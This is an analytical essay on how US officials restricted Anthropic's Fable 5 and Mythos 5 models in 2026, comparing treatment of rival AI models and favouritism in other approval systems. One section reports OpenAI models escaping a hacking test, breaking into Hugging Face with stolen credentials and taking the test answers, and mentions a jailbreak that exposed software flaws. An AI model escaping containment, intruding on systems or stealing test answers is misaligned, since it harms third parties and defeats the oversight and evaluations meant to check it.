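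The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or company without a trial. In 2017, Congress barred federal agencies from using software made by Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. Kaspersky sued and lost in the D.C. Circuit the next year. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer, and the court thought Congress was trying to keep Russia out of federal systems, not to punish the company. In 2020, a federal court in Texas rejected a similar claim by Huawei, a Chinese company, after Congress barred agencies from buying its equipment and from contracting with firms that relied on it.

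Congress can therefore name a company in a law if something about that company explains the burden the law puts on it. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled for Con Edison, a New York utility, because it found that state legislators had punished the company over an outage at a nuclear plant by barring it from passing the costs on to customers. But courts generally apply the ban on bills of attainder only to legislatures, so it would not have helped Anthropic against letters from Lutnick or Hegseth. The ban could matter if Congress wrote a frontier AI law to hurt one developer.

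### Why judges defer on national security

Judges have sensible reasons to defer to the government. They know less than intelligence agencies about foreign threats, and they may be unable to discuss the evidence in public. Officials also have to act on predictions, because proof that a model will help an attacker may not exist until an attack has happened.

When courts defer to the government on security, officials can use a security reason to hide another motive. During his 2016 campaign, Trump called for a ban on Muslims entering the United States. As president he restricted travel from several mostly Muslim countries, and in Trump v. Hawaii (2018) the Supreme Court upheld the restrictions. The majority considered his statements but concluded that security concerns could reasonably explain the policy.

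Judicial deference probably weakens class-of-one claims most, because a company has to rule out every rational basis and officials can nearly always name a security concern. It also weakens attainder claims, since judges treat preventing an attack as a purpose other than punishment. Under the APA, a judge may accept a forecast on thin evidence or rely on classified material that the company never sees. Deference should weaken retaliation claims least, because a judge can assess an official's motive, such as anger about a newspaper interview, without understanding cyberweapons. Even so, two courts disagreed about the motive for the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and the court that deferred more found no retaliation.

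Some security cases fail on evidence that anyone can understand. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington blocked the Pentagon from labelling the phone maker Xiaomi a Chinese military company. The Pentagon had relied partly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had also received. A developer could similarly argue that a jailbreak doesn't justify restricting its model alone if the jailbreak works on everyone else's models too. But Xiaomi sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a developer could not simply use the same route to challenge an export control.

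### Signs an outsider can check

Customers and journalists, who can't force the government to release its emails, can still compare what officials did with what they would have done if safety were their only concern. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a good test case because more of its paperwork became public than that of any other model restriction that year.

One sign of good faith is a standard that officials published before they acted, since they are less likely to have written it with one company in mind. There was no such standard in June. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry and the government had not agreed how severe a jailbreak must be to cause alarm. One source thought a common scale might have prevented the export controls. The lack of a standard counts only slightly against the government, because somebody has to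 deal with a new danger before there are rules for it. But officials could no longer use that excuse by August, when they had a framework and chose not to publish it.

The evidence should also be specific to the model that officials restrict. A quick check is whether the government's explanation would still make sense with a rival's name in it. Amazon's report partly passes this check. It described a particular way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic says other models could write the same code. The report is weaker evidence for restricting Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to selected partners. A method that worked on Fable 5, the public model, shows little about whether the wrong people had access to Mythos 5.

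A restriction should reduce the stated danger and do little else. The June order fit the danger poorly because the ban depended on nationality, which didn't affect the danger. A poor fit doesn't have to come from malice, though, since a department that has only export controls will tend to use them.

Officials who restrict a model because it is dangerous should be able to say what would remove the danger. Lutnick's first letter set no conditions for lifting the ban. His last letter allowed Commerce to reimpose it "should circumstances change". *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), an article by government-contracts lawyers at the law firm Spencer Fane, pointed out that he gave no criteria for doing so.

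Officials' own words can be the most direct evidence of motive, but it matters whether the speaker made the decision. Rozenshtein reported that Hegseth celebrated the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had made "the right move" when it threw Anthropic out. This is good evidence of Hegseth's feelings, but weaker evidence of why the order was issued, because Lutnick signed it. A senior official also told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem had led to the controls and damaged the government's trust (Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). That remark could reflect a safety concern, since a company that won't repair a dangerous flaw is riskier than one that will. It could also reflect the earlier dispute, since government lawyers in the Pentagon case also used the word "trust"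 and blamed its loss largely on Anthropic's tone in the press.

The June order looks poor by most of these signs, but an honest government in a hurry might have issued much the same order. Comparing how officials treated other developers' models is a better way to tell haste from hostility, because haste alone shouldn't keep hurting the same company. The comparison is useful only if the other model has similar abilities, safeguards and users, and officials knew about it.

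### How officials treated comparable models

| Case | Reported danger | Government action | Legal form | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | A jailbreak that exposed software flaws and produced attack code in one case | Ban on foreign access, which led to a worldwide shutdown | Export-control letter, with criminal penalties | 18 days |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | The same jailbreak report; reportedly also partners with links to China | The same ban, then access for approved organisations | The same letter, later amended | 14 days, then 4 days of limited access |
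| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | The same level of ability, according to Anthropic | None reported | None | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Strong hacking abilities; no known incident before its release | Limited launch to approved customers | Informal request | 13 days |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | Unknown, because the company published no safety tests | None reported | None | None |
| OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack | Models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems | A briefing and monitoring | None | None |

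Anthropic's defenders most often cite GPT-5.5 as a comparison. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that it matched the abilities of the Mythos preview model, which Anthropic had kept from the public. GPT-5.5 was already on general sale. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The R Street Institute argued that a control truly based on national security would have applied across the industry.

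Anthropic also said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. If that is right and this kind of help was dangerous, a model that gave it to anyone who asked was at least as urgent a problem as one that had to be jailbroken first. If the help was harmless, the demonstration didn't justify a ban. The best reply is that the jailbreak might have unlocked more than Amazon demonstrated, including abilities that GPT-5.5 didn't have. That is plausible because Fable 5 was the newer and probably the stronger model, but the government would need tests to show it and has published none.

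The restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol lasted nearly as long as the one on Fable 5 but was much gentler. OpenAI kept some customers and faced no criminal penalties, partly because Sol, unlike Fable 5, was not yet public. OpenAI had also been working with officials on the release since before the Fable 5 shutdown, a source told Axios. This makes it less likely that officials restricted Sol just to make their treatment of Anthropic look even-handed, although early talks don't prove that they had already planned a restriction.

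The White House denies that it restricted Sol. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases rests "entirely with the companies". That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement on launch day that the government had to clear customers first (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). If officials can disown an informal restriction afterwards, a company that wants to compare its own treatment with it must first prove that the restriction existed.

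The release of Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, released the model on July 8, while OpenAI was still waiting to sell Sol widely. Musk has at times been an ally of the president, and there appear to be no reports that the government asked his company to hold Grok back. But Axios noted that the company didn't claim to beat its rivals' largest and latest models, and Musk compared Grok 4.5 to Anthropic's Opus family. Officials had left the Opus models on sale throughout June, so they seem to have treated Grok much like the Anthropic models closest to it.

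However, outsiders can't confirm that the danger was similar. Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5* reported that the company had released the model without any safety benchmarks, whereas OpenAI had documented cases in which GPT-5.6 overstepped its instructions. When a developer publishes less, critics have less evidence to compare. CAISI had an agreement to test Musk's models, but if it tested Grok 4.5, it doesn't appear to have published the results.

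There is better evidence that the government has favoured Musk's xAI as a supplier. In 2025, officials told the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to add Grok to its approved products, according to documents described in Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*. The agency had already approved OpenAI, Google and Anthropic but had left Grok out. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI agreed in February 2026 to let the military use Grok in classified systems, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. The 2025 intervention looks like a favour, but it doesn't show that anyone spared Grok from a safety restriction.

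### The response to the Hugging Face attack

The most serious known incident of the summer led to the mildest response. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The company had been testing how well Sol and a stronger, unreleased prototype could hack, with the safeguards against dangerous requests reduced. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the test environment and reach the internet. They then used stolen login details and further flaws to break into Hugging Face's production database and take the answers to the test.

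Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to Mitchell's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls* (2026). OpenAI had put Sol on general sale on July 9. OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity. But Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed it only well after the threat was over and somebody had alerted the FBI, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

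A White House official said Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026)). On July 29 Trump told reporters that the government was "looking at controls" but had to avoid falling behind China. He added, "I know many of these people. I don't want to restrict them". No federal order against OpenAI or Sol appears to have followed.

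Others did more. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation in August, and Axios reported in September that a Senate subcommittee under Josh Hawley was also investigating. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI deactivated the prototype and said in August that it would slow its development of new models while it overhauled its research systems.

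Differences in risk justify some of this restraint. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype, and customers could not use the version of Sol that took part in the attack. OpenAI (2026) argued that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Taking Sol off the market would not have prevented an accident in OpenAI's laboratory.

But that is a reason for a different remedy, such as an order to secure the test environment, not for doing nothing. The attack also proved that Sol could help break into a real company once its safeguards were down. Officials had worried about much the same thing with Fable 5, based on a demonstration. Commerce had stretched export law to respond to that demonstration, so a lack of clear legal authority doesn't fully explain why it didn't act on the real attack.

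A second set of break-ins makes it harder to argue that officials were protecting OpenAI. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its own models' intrusions at three organisations only days later. Officials don't appear to have restricted Anthropic either, although the break-ins gave them an excuse and Lutnick's letter had reserved the right to restore the ban. But punishing Anthropic a week or so after letting OpenAI off for a larger attack would have been awkward, so this is only moderate evidence that the administration wasn't hostile to Anthropic.

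### Risk, hostility or the lack of a process

Real differences in risk explain the treatment of Grok 4.5 fairly well, if the model was as far behind as it seemed. They also explain why officials held back Sol and not OpenAI's older models. They explain the treatment of GPT-5.5 least well, unless the government has undisclosed tests showing that the jailbreak of Fable 5 could do much more than Amazon demonstrated.

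Hostility to Anthropic would explain why it received the only formal order, which carried criminal penalties, three months after the Pentagon blacklisted it. Just Security noted in June that the lack of an explanation was already leading people to suspect such hostility. But the government was divided about Anthropic. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported in May that the White House was moving towards welcoming the company back because its models were too powerful to ignore. Officials who wanted to use those models had little reason to invent a pretext for shutting them down.

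Another measure from June supports either view. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported that a national security directive on June 5 required agencies to end contracts with any AI company that limits how the government uses its technology. The directive applies to every supplier, which suggests that officials cared about the principle and not just about Anthropic. But some experts saw it as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so officials may have written a general rule with one company in mind.

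The lack of a standard process explains the widest range of cases. Anthropic got an order after Amazon's chief executive raised a problem with the White House, while OpenAI got a request after weeks of talks with officials. After the Hugging Face attack, nobody seems to have known whose job it was to respond. Sam Altman told CNBC that Sol's release was "our first time through it". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that even David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned within weeks that restricting America's most advanced models would undercut the president's strategy.

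This explanation is almost too convenient, because disorder is compatible with nearly any pattern of decisions. It also doesn't rule out hostility, since an official who dislikes a company can do more to harm it when there are no rules to follow. The most likely explanation is that improvisation produced most of the differences in form and length, and that the existing quarrel with Anthropic made some officials more willing to believe the worst about Fable 5. There is little evidence that the quarrel had this effect, and the main reason to take the possibility seriously is the comparison with GPT-5.5.

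Three kinds of evidence would settle much of this. Someone could run the same jailbreak tests on Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Sol. If Fable 5 gave an attacker more help, the risk explanation would become much stronger. Commerce could release a list of the other jailbreak reports it received in the spring and what it did about each. If it had ten and acted on one, it would need to explain why it chose that one. If Amazon's was the only report to reach a cabinet secretary, chance would explain a good deal. Drafts and emails could show whether anyone had wanted to restrict Anthropic before Amazon's report arrived, and whether officials had considered a milder step.

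Almost none of this is public. Outsiders know the dates of the restrictions in the table and have seen Lutnick's letters, but most of what they know about the danger comes from the developers. The list of restrictions may also be incomplete, since other companies may have received private letters or requests. In the Pentagon case, a lawsuit revealed the memo and the email that Judge Lin relied on, but no lawsuit appears to have revealed similar documents about the June order.

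On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and how they would treat developers with comparable models consistently (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They also asked which laws officials relied on when they informally told a company to change a model. The senators requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, but none appears to have become public.

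CAISI would be the obvious body to run the comparative tests. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If they compared Anthropic's models with OpenAI's, the results might go first to the people whose decisions the comparison was meant to test.

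## What other industries show about favouritism in official approvals

Officials have made only a handful of known decisions to restrict a frontier model, too few to reveal a pattern. Other agencies have ruled on thousands of company requests, so researchers can measure which companies did well and study why. An approval system could allow favouritism through secrecy, vague standards, bargaining over terms, or fixed costs that large companies bear more easily. Each of these mattered in at least one of the cases below, but secrecy mattered less than one might expect.

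### Tariff exemptions and campaign donations

In 2018 and 2019 the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods worth about $550 billion a year. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative, which answers to the president, for an exemption for a product. The office said it would be more willing to grant one if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, nobody outside China made a substitute, or the product was not strategically important to China.

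Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, compared these decisions with companies' political spending. Importers filed 52,747 applications, and the study covers the 7,015 from publicly traded companies with complete data. Officials approved 14.6 per cent of those 7,015. The researchers used donations and lobbying from the 2016 election cycle, before the tariffs existed, so the companies can't have spent that money to get exemptions. They estimated how the chance of approval varied with political spending relative to company size, among companies with similar products and finances.

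| Difference between applications | Estimated change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans higher by one standard deviation | +3.9 percentage points |
| Donations to Democrats higher by one standard deviation | −3.4 points |
| Lobbying higher by one standard deviation | +2.2 points |
| Substitute available outside China | −3.3 points |
| Finished product instead of a part | −1.7 points |

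A standard deviation measures how much companies typically differ. For a company with $1 billion in assets, it is about $6,000 in donations to Republicans or $1,750 to Democrats. Such small sums probably didn't buy much favour by themselves. They are more likely a sign that a company has wider ties to one party.

The most telling result is that companies that donated to Democrats did worse. Knowing how to explain their case to officials might help politically active companies, but it wouldn't make donors to one party do worse. The donation results held up after excluding heavily Republican states and industries and controlling for the number of jobs at each company. The lobbying result was weaker and was not statistically significant in comparisons within the same state.

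Fotak and colleagues estimate that political spending added 94 approvals to a total that would otherwise have been 928. This is a net figure, so it excludes rewards and punishments that cancelled each other out. They also estimate that an approval raised the median company's market value by about $51 million. An exemption covered every importer of the same product, so a favoured company's rivals could benefit too. Permission to release an AI model helps only its developer, so a biased decision does more harm to competitors.

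The study's findings on strategic importance to China conflict with its own summary figures. The study reports that this was the most important factor, lowering the chance of approval by 67 points, and that officials "virtually never" approved such products. But these products made up 62 per cent of approvals and only 35 per cent of rejections, which implies that officials approved about 23 per cent of them and 9 per cent of everything else. The donation results barely change when the researchers leave this factor out, so they probably still hold. The reassuring claim that officials mainly followed their stated criteria is less well supported.

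The same administration ran a separate exemption process for steel and aluminium tariffs. Fotak and colleagues examined 14,671 requests and found no link between political spending and approval. The Commerce Department handled the process, the public could comment on each request, and an inspector general supervised it. The researchers plausibly attribute their finding to this openness and oversight, but Commerce also approved nearly 89 per cent of the requests, so officials had fewer refusals to use as punishment. Even so, the department's inspector general warned in 2019 that off-the-record contacts between officials and companies gave an appearance of improper influence.

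Vague standards, and the lack of anyone to check how officials applied them, explain the favouritism in the China process better than secrecy does. Secrecy alone can't explain it, because the applications and decisions were on public websites, and share prices suggest that investors expected well-connected companies to succeed. Officials can justify almost any answer by citing "harm to American interests", much as they can by citing "national security risks" under the White House's framework for frontier models.

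The study covers one administration. According to its research brief for the Cato Institute, data were still being gathered on the few exemptions the Biden administration processed. This matters less than usual here, because the same president is now deciding how to treat AI developers. Congress has its own weaknesses when it makes such decisions. *Protection for Free* (Ludema, Mayda and Mishra, 2013) examined tariff-suspension bills from 1999 to 2006 and found that objections from competing American firms affected whether Congress passed them. Letting rivals object makes secret favours harder, but it also gives them a way to obstruct a competitor.

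### Merger reviews and congressional committees

Of the older systems discussed here, merger review looks most like pre-release review of a frontier model. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department review large mergers before they go ahead. The first stage usually lasts 30 days, but the agencies can demand more information, which can add months. They have to judge whether a merger "may" substantially reduce competition, which is a forecast, and they rely heavily on confidential documents from the companies.

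*The Politics of M&A Antitrust* (Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao, 2020) found that merging companies got relatively favourable reviews if they were based in the constituency of a powerful member of a committee that oversees the antitrust agencies. ProMarket (2017) identifies the committees as the House and Senate judiciary committees. Their members have no formal vote on mergers, but they can question the agencies' leaders and influence the agencies' budgets and powers.

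The results could mislead if powerful politicians happen to represent places whose companies propose harmless mergers. The researchers therefore looked at cases where a company lost or gained a powerful representative for reasons unrelated to its merger. They also ran the comparison for equally powerful politicians whose committees had no authority over antitrust. An earlier version of the paper, *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews* (2017), linked the politicians' interest in these reviews to lobbying, donations and previous business connections. The published version adds voters' interests and ideology.

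Mehta and colleagues conclude that politics "adversely interferes" with the agencies' independence. The evidence for influence is stronger than the evidence for harm, because a favourable review may also have been correct. A member of Congress who tells an agency about local jobs might be giving it useful information.

The vague standard is part of the problem because it lets an agency clear or fight a merger without obviously breaking the law. Delay also gives companies a reason to seek help. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Costs of M&A Antitrust Review and Acquirer Lobbying* (2018) describes research on how buyers in public deals worth over $100 million between 2008 and 2014 used lobbying to manage the costs and risks of review. A frontier developer that loses part of its lead with each week of delay has at least as strong a reason to seek help from a friendly politician.

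The merger study weakens the case for moving AI review away from the White House. Congress designed the Federal Trade Commission to be independent of the president, yet pressure still reached the reviewers through Congress. The exact pattern may not recur with AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco and share senators. Local loyalty would give politicians little reason to favour one over the other, though it could help both against a developer based elsewhere.

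### Drug approval and the advantage of coming first

Unequal results can also appear when officials have no favourites. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, has studied this in drug approval. In *Early-Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Carpenter, Moffitt, Moore and colleagues (2010) asked why a regulator might give the first companies in a market easier treatment than later ones. They built a mathematical model of a regulator that is unsure how good each product is, and tested it against how long the FDA took to review new drug applications.

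In the model, later companies are at a disadvantage even if their products are better. Industry influence of the kind Stigler described could produce this result, but so could pressure from patients. When a disease has no treatment, patients and the press demand a decision on the first drug because more patients die with each month of delay. Once that drug is on sale, the FDA faces less pressure to decide on the second, so the second company waits longer even if nobody at the agency wants to harm it.

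Faster approvals for established firms are poor evidence of favouritism, because an honest regulator could also approve those firms faster. If officials cleared OpenAI's models in a week and a newcomer's in a month, they might be protecting OpenAI, or they might just know its safeguards better.

The FDA's bias may even be reversed in AI. Patients badly want the first drug, whereas officials fear the first model with a new ability. Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed officials in April partly because nothing like it had existed before. If another company reaches the same level six months later, officials may be used to that ability, defenders may have fixed the obvious flaws, and blocking the model may achieve little. Early developers could then face the heaviest restrictions, while later ones benefit from the precedent.

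The advantage of knowing the reviewers is more likely to carry over to frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with CAISI since 2024, so their staff know what its testers look for. A newcomer has to learn this during its first review, probably while its customers wait.

The cost of testing can also lead a regulator to make different mistakes with large and small companies. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models a regulator that knows less about a product than the company that made it. Before deciding whether to apply for approval, the company can run tests, and the regulator sees the results. In the model, when the testing period is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large companies, for which tests are cheap, and to reject good ones from small companies. When the testing period is long, the pattern reverses.

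The model shows that a regulator can treat companies of different sizes unequally while applying one standard to all of them. It doesn't predict that a 30-day AI review will favour large developers, because "short" in the model doesn't correspond to a number of days. The effect is probably small among the leading developers, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all afford any plausible test. The company most at risk is one that has just trained its first frontier model and has little money left.

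### Chip licences in return for revenue

Nvidia and AMD design the chips that train and run most advanced AI models. In April 2025 the Commerce Department, citing national security, told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. That August the two companies agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in China, as part of a deal to obtain licences, according to Lowenkron and Sasso (2025).

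The deal had almost no legal form. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia didn't think it had to pay until it saw "a true regulatory document", according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*. But AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that her company had its licences and was ready to pay, according to investingLive's *AMD ready to ship licensed AI chips to China* (2025). When terms are this informal, a company's costs can depend on how willing it is to resist the government.

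The payment was also legally doubtful. TechTarget's *Trump fee for Nvidia, AMD China exports could face legal battle* noted that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The 2018 export-control law that Lutnick later used against Anthropic forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application.

The administration soon changed its method. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China and that the United States would receive 25 per cent, ArcaMax reported. A rule published in January required Chinese buyers to adopt compliance procedures, including checks on their own customers, and required independent testers in the United States to examine the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). Because a Taiwanese company makes the H200, chips sent to the United States for testing count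 as imports, and the government can charge a 25 per cent tariff on them before they go on to China. This was presumably a way around the ban on export taxes.

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released figures showing that the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December and May. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) noted that the buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly backed by the Chinese military.

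By then the trade had stalled. Nvidia first shipped H200 chips to China only in August, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending October 25, but in November Kress, by now interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Beijing had restricted imports and that about 600,000 chips were sitting in Hong Kong. The licences and the tariff were still in place in late 2026, but they covered little trade.

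Bargaining was the main problem in this case. A chip that would help the Chinese military would help it just as much after the US government had taken 15 per cent of the price. A payment also encourages officials to approve the products that sell best, which may be the most powerful ones. The payment had nothing to do with security even under the best defence of it, which is that the administration had decided limited sales were safe enough and saw no reason not to profit from them.

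There is little evidence that officials preferred one of the two companies to the other. The arrangement favoured companies important enough to negotiate with the president. Reuters reported that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied for months before officials eased the H200 rules. A small chip designer could hardly have done the same. But bargaining can also hurt the company that does it. Nvidia warned investors that a revenue share could help competitors that didn't have to pay one.

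This case applies to frontier AI more directly than the others because the Commerce Department used the same statute in both. Commerce restored Fable 5 after Anthropic made promises about how it would release future models, and outsiders can't tell which of those promises reduced the danger and which only helped secure a settlement. Nobody has reported that an AI developer paid for permission to release a model. But in 2025, according to Fortune, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the chip deal as a template for other companies with sensitive technology.

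Anthropic's defenders have made little use of a comparison with the chip approvals. In June, days after the period covered by the committee's figures, Commerce barred even Canadians from using Fable 5 under a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China. It had just approved large shipments of AI chips to Chinese companies that the Pentagon associates with the military. Chips and models pose different dangers, and the chip approvals came with conditions, but it is hard to believe that one consistent view of the Chinese threat produced both decisions.

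### TikTok and a law that officials didn't enforce

The TikTok case lacked the vagueness of the others. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok and its Chinese owner, ByteDance. Unless ByteDance sold TikTok's American business by January 19, 2025, companies such as Apple and Google could no longer distribute or host the app in the United States. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each user. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in TikTok v. Garland.

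Congress had let the president extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certified that a sale was well advanced. Trump didn't use this power. On his first day in office he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he renewed the instruction four times that year. The December before he took office, he had been unusually open about a motive unrelated to security, saying he had "a warm spot" for TikTok, which he credited with helping him among young voters.

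Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores in January and restored it in February, after receiving letters from the Justice Department. In the letters, the department assured them and several other companies that they had broken no law and that the government was giving up any claims against them. The letters became public only in July, after a software engineer obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act.

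The sale closed on January 22, 2026, a year and three days late. The cloud company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15 per cent of the new American business. ByteDance kept just under the 20 per cent at which the law would have presumed Chinese control. Trump had already declared that the deal satisfied the law, but critics in Congress doubted it because the new company would license TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance. No court appears to have settled whether the licence was legal, and with the sale complete, little was left to enforce by late 2026.

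Rivals such as Meta and YouTube might have gained millions of users if TikTok had shut down, but they had no obvious way to demand that the government enforce the law. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision to leave a law unenforced. The delay eventually led to a sale, which TikTok's defenders can say is what Congress wanted, rather than a ban. The delay also let the White House influence who bought the business. The buyers included Oracle, whose co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of the president.

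The secret letters made the favour easier to grant, and bargaining over the sale gave officials a reason to keep granting it. A precise statute with a fixed date and enormous penalties didn't prevent either. This weakens the case that Congress can cure favouritism in AI by defining dangerous models more exactly, since officials could decline to enforce that definition too. The comparison is limited, however, because TikTok had about 170 million American users who would have noticed a ban, whereas few people would miss a model that had never gone on sale. A president's decision to spare a dangerous model would probably be less popular than a decision to spare a video app.

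### Why frontier AI is harder to study

The statistical method that exposed favouritism in tariff exemptions won't work for frontier models. Suppose politically friendly developers had an 18.5 per cent chance of approval and others had 14.6 per cent, which is about the difference that one standard deviation of Republican donations made in the tariff cases. A researcher would need roughly 1,400 decisions in each group for a good chance of detecting that difference, according to a standard statistical calculation. The government might make ten or twenty such decisions about frontier models in a year. Only blatant favouritism would be detectable statistically, so investigators have to rely on documents and close comparisons between individual cases.

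Having few applicants also changes how officials and companies behave. A trade official handling thousands of applications can't know most of the applicants, so favours probably depend on general signals such as party ties. An official reviewing frontier models can know every chief executive personally. Each company will also return with another model within months, so a favour or a grudge could affect many later decisions. But the leading developers watch closely how officials treat their rivals, and a developer with good lawyers is more likely to complain than a typical importer.

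Confidentiality is a serious obstacle but not a complete one. The Office of Congressman Gregory W. Meeks notes that Commerce must give information about export licences to the chair or senior minority member of the responsible congressional committee on request. This presumably covers private letters to AI developers, since Commerce issues them under the same law. Such information can become public, as the committee's chip figures did, but those came out nearly six months after the last approval they covered.

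Classified test results are a harder problem. The tariff researchers could allow for legitimate differences between applications because they knew, for example, whether each product had a substitute outside China. For a frontier model, the most important legitimate difference is how much it would help an attacker, and under the June 2 order officials measure that with a classified test. Without the scores, even someone with a complete list of approvals and refusals couldn't tell whether a developer was favoured or its model was less dangerous.

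## Procedures that guard against selective use

There would be so few decisions that statistics would expose only blatant favouritism, so the law has to make each decision hard to manipulate and require a record that someone can check. Several safeguards could help, but each would take officials some time or reduce their secrecy. Most do more to stop officials from punishing a company than to stop them from sparing one.

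### Criteria, tests and comparable models

Publishing the criteria for restricting a model before officials know whose model will be affected makes it harder for them to invent a standard to fit one company. Anthropic is working with other companies to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks because it wants developers and governments to be able to discuss each one "in consistent terms". A government could use the scale as one of its criteria, for example by promising to leave a model on sale if a jailbreak scored low on all four of the scale's measures.

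Published criteria tell attackers and developers roughly what they can do without being stopped, although officials can limit this by keeping the test questions secret. Officials can evade the safeguard most easily by publishing vague criteria. They could also choose a criterion that only one company fails, because there are few frontier developers and people in the field know each model's weaknesses. Anthropic's framework would have the agency review which developers it covers at least once a year and take comments from industry, academics and civil society, who might point out a rule tailored to one company.

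Someone other than officials and competitors should also test the claim that triggers a restriction. In June that claim came from Amazon. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said the government ran its own tests. But the government has published no results, and it isn't clear whether it ran the tests before or after issuing the order. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). She may well be right, but Anthropic chose her, so her opinion isn't a substitute for an independent test.

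An evaluator whom neither side chose would make it harder for a rival to exaggerate a flaw, or for an official to use a weak report as a pretext. It would also delay the decision by a few days, and more people would learn how the attack works. Officials could get around a requirement for independent evaluation by picking a sympathetic evaluator, or by commissioning several tests and citing the worst result. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, so that developers can't choose a lenient one. Random assignment would also stop officials from choosing a harsh one, though it achieves little if only two or three organisations are qualified.

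A duty to check comparable models guards most directly against officials sparing a favoured developer. Evaluators would try the same attack on rival models, and if it worked, officials would have to restrict those models too or justify treating them differently. These checks can be quick for a software flaw. Anthropic ran the exploit demonstration from Amazon's report on at least eight other models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

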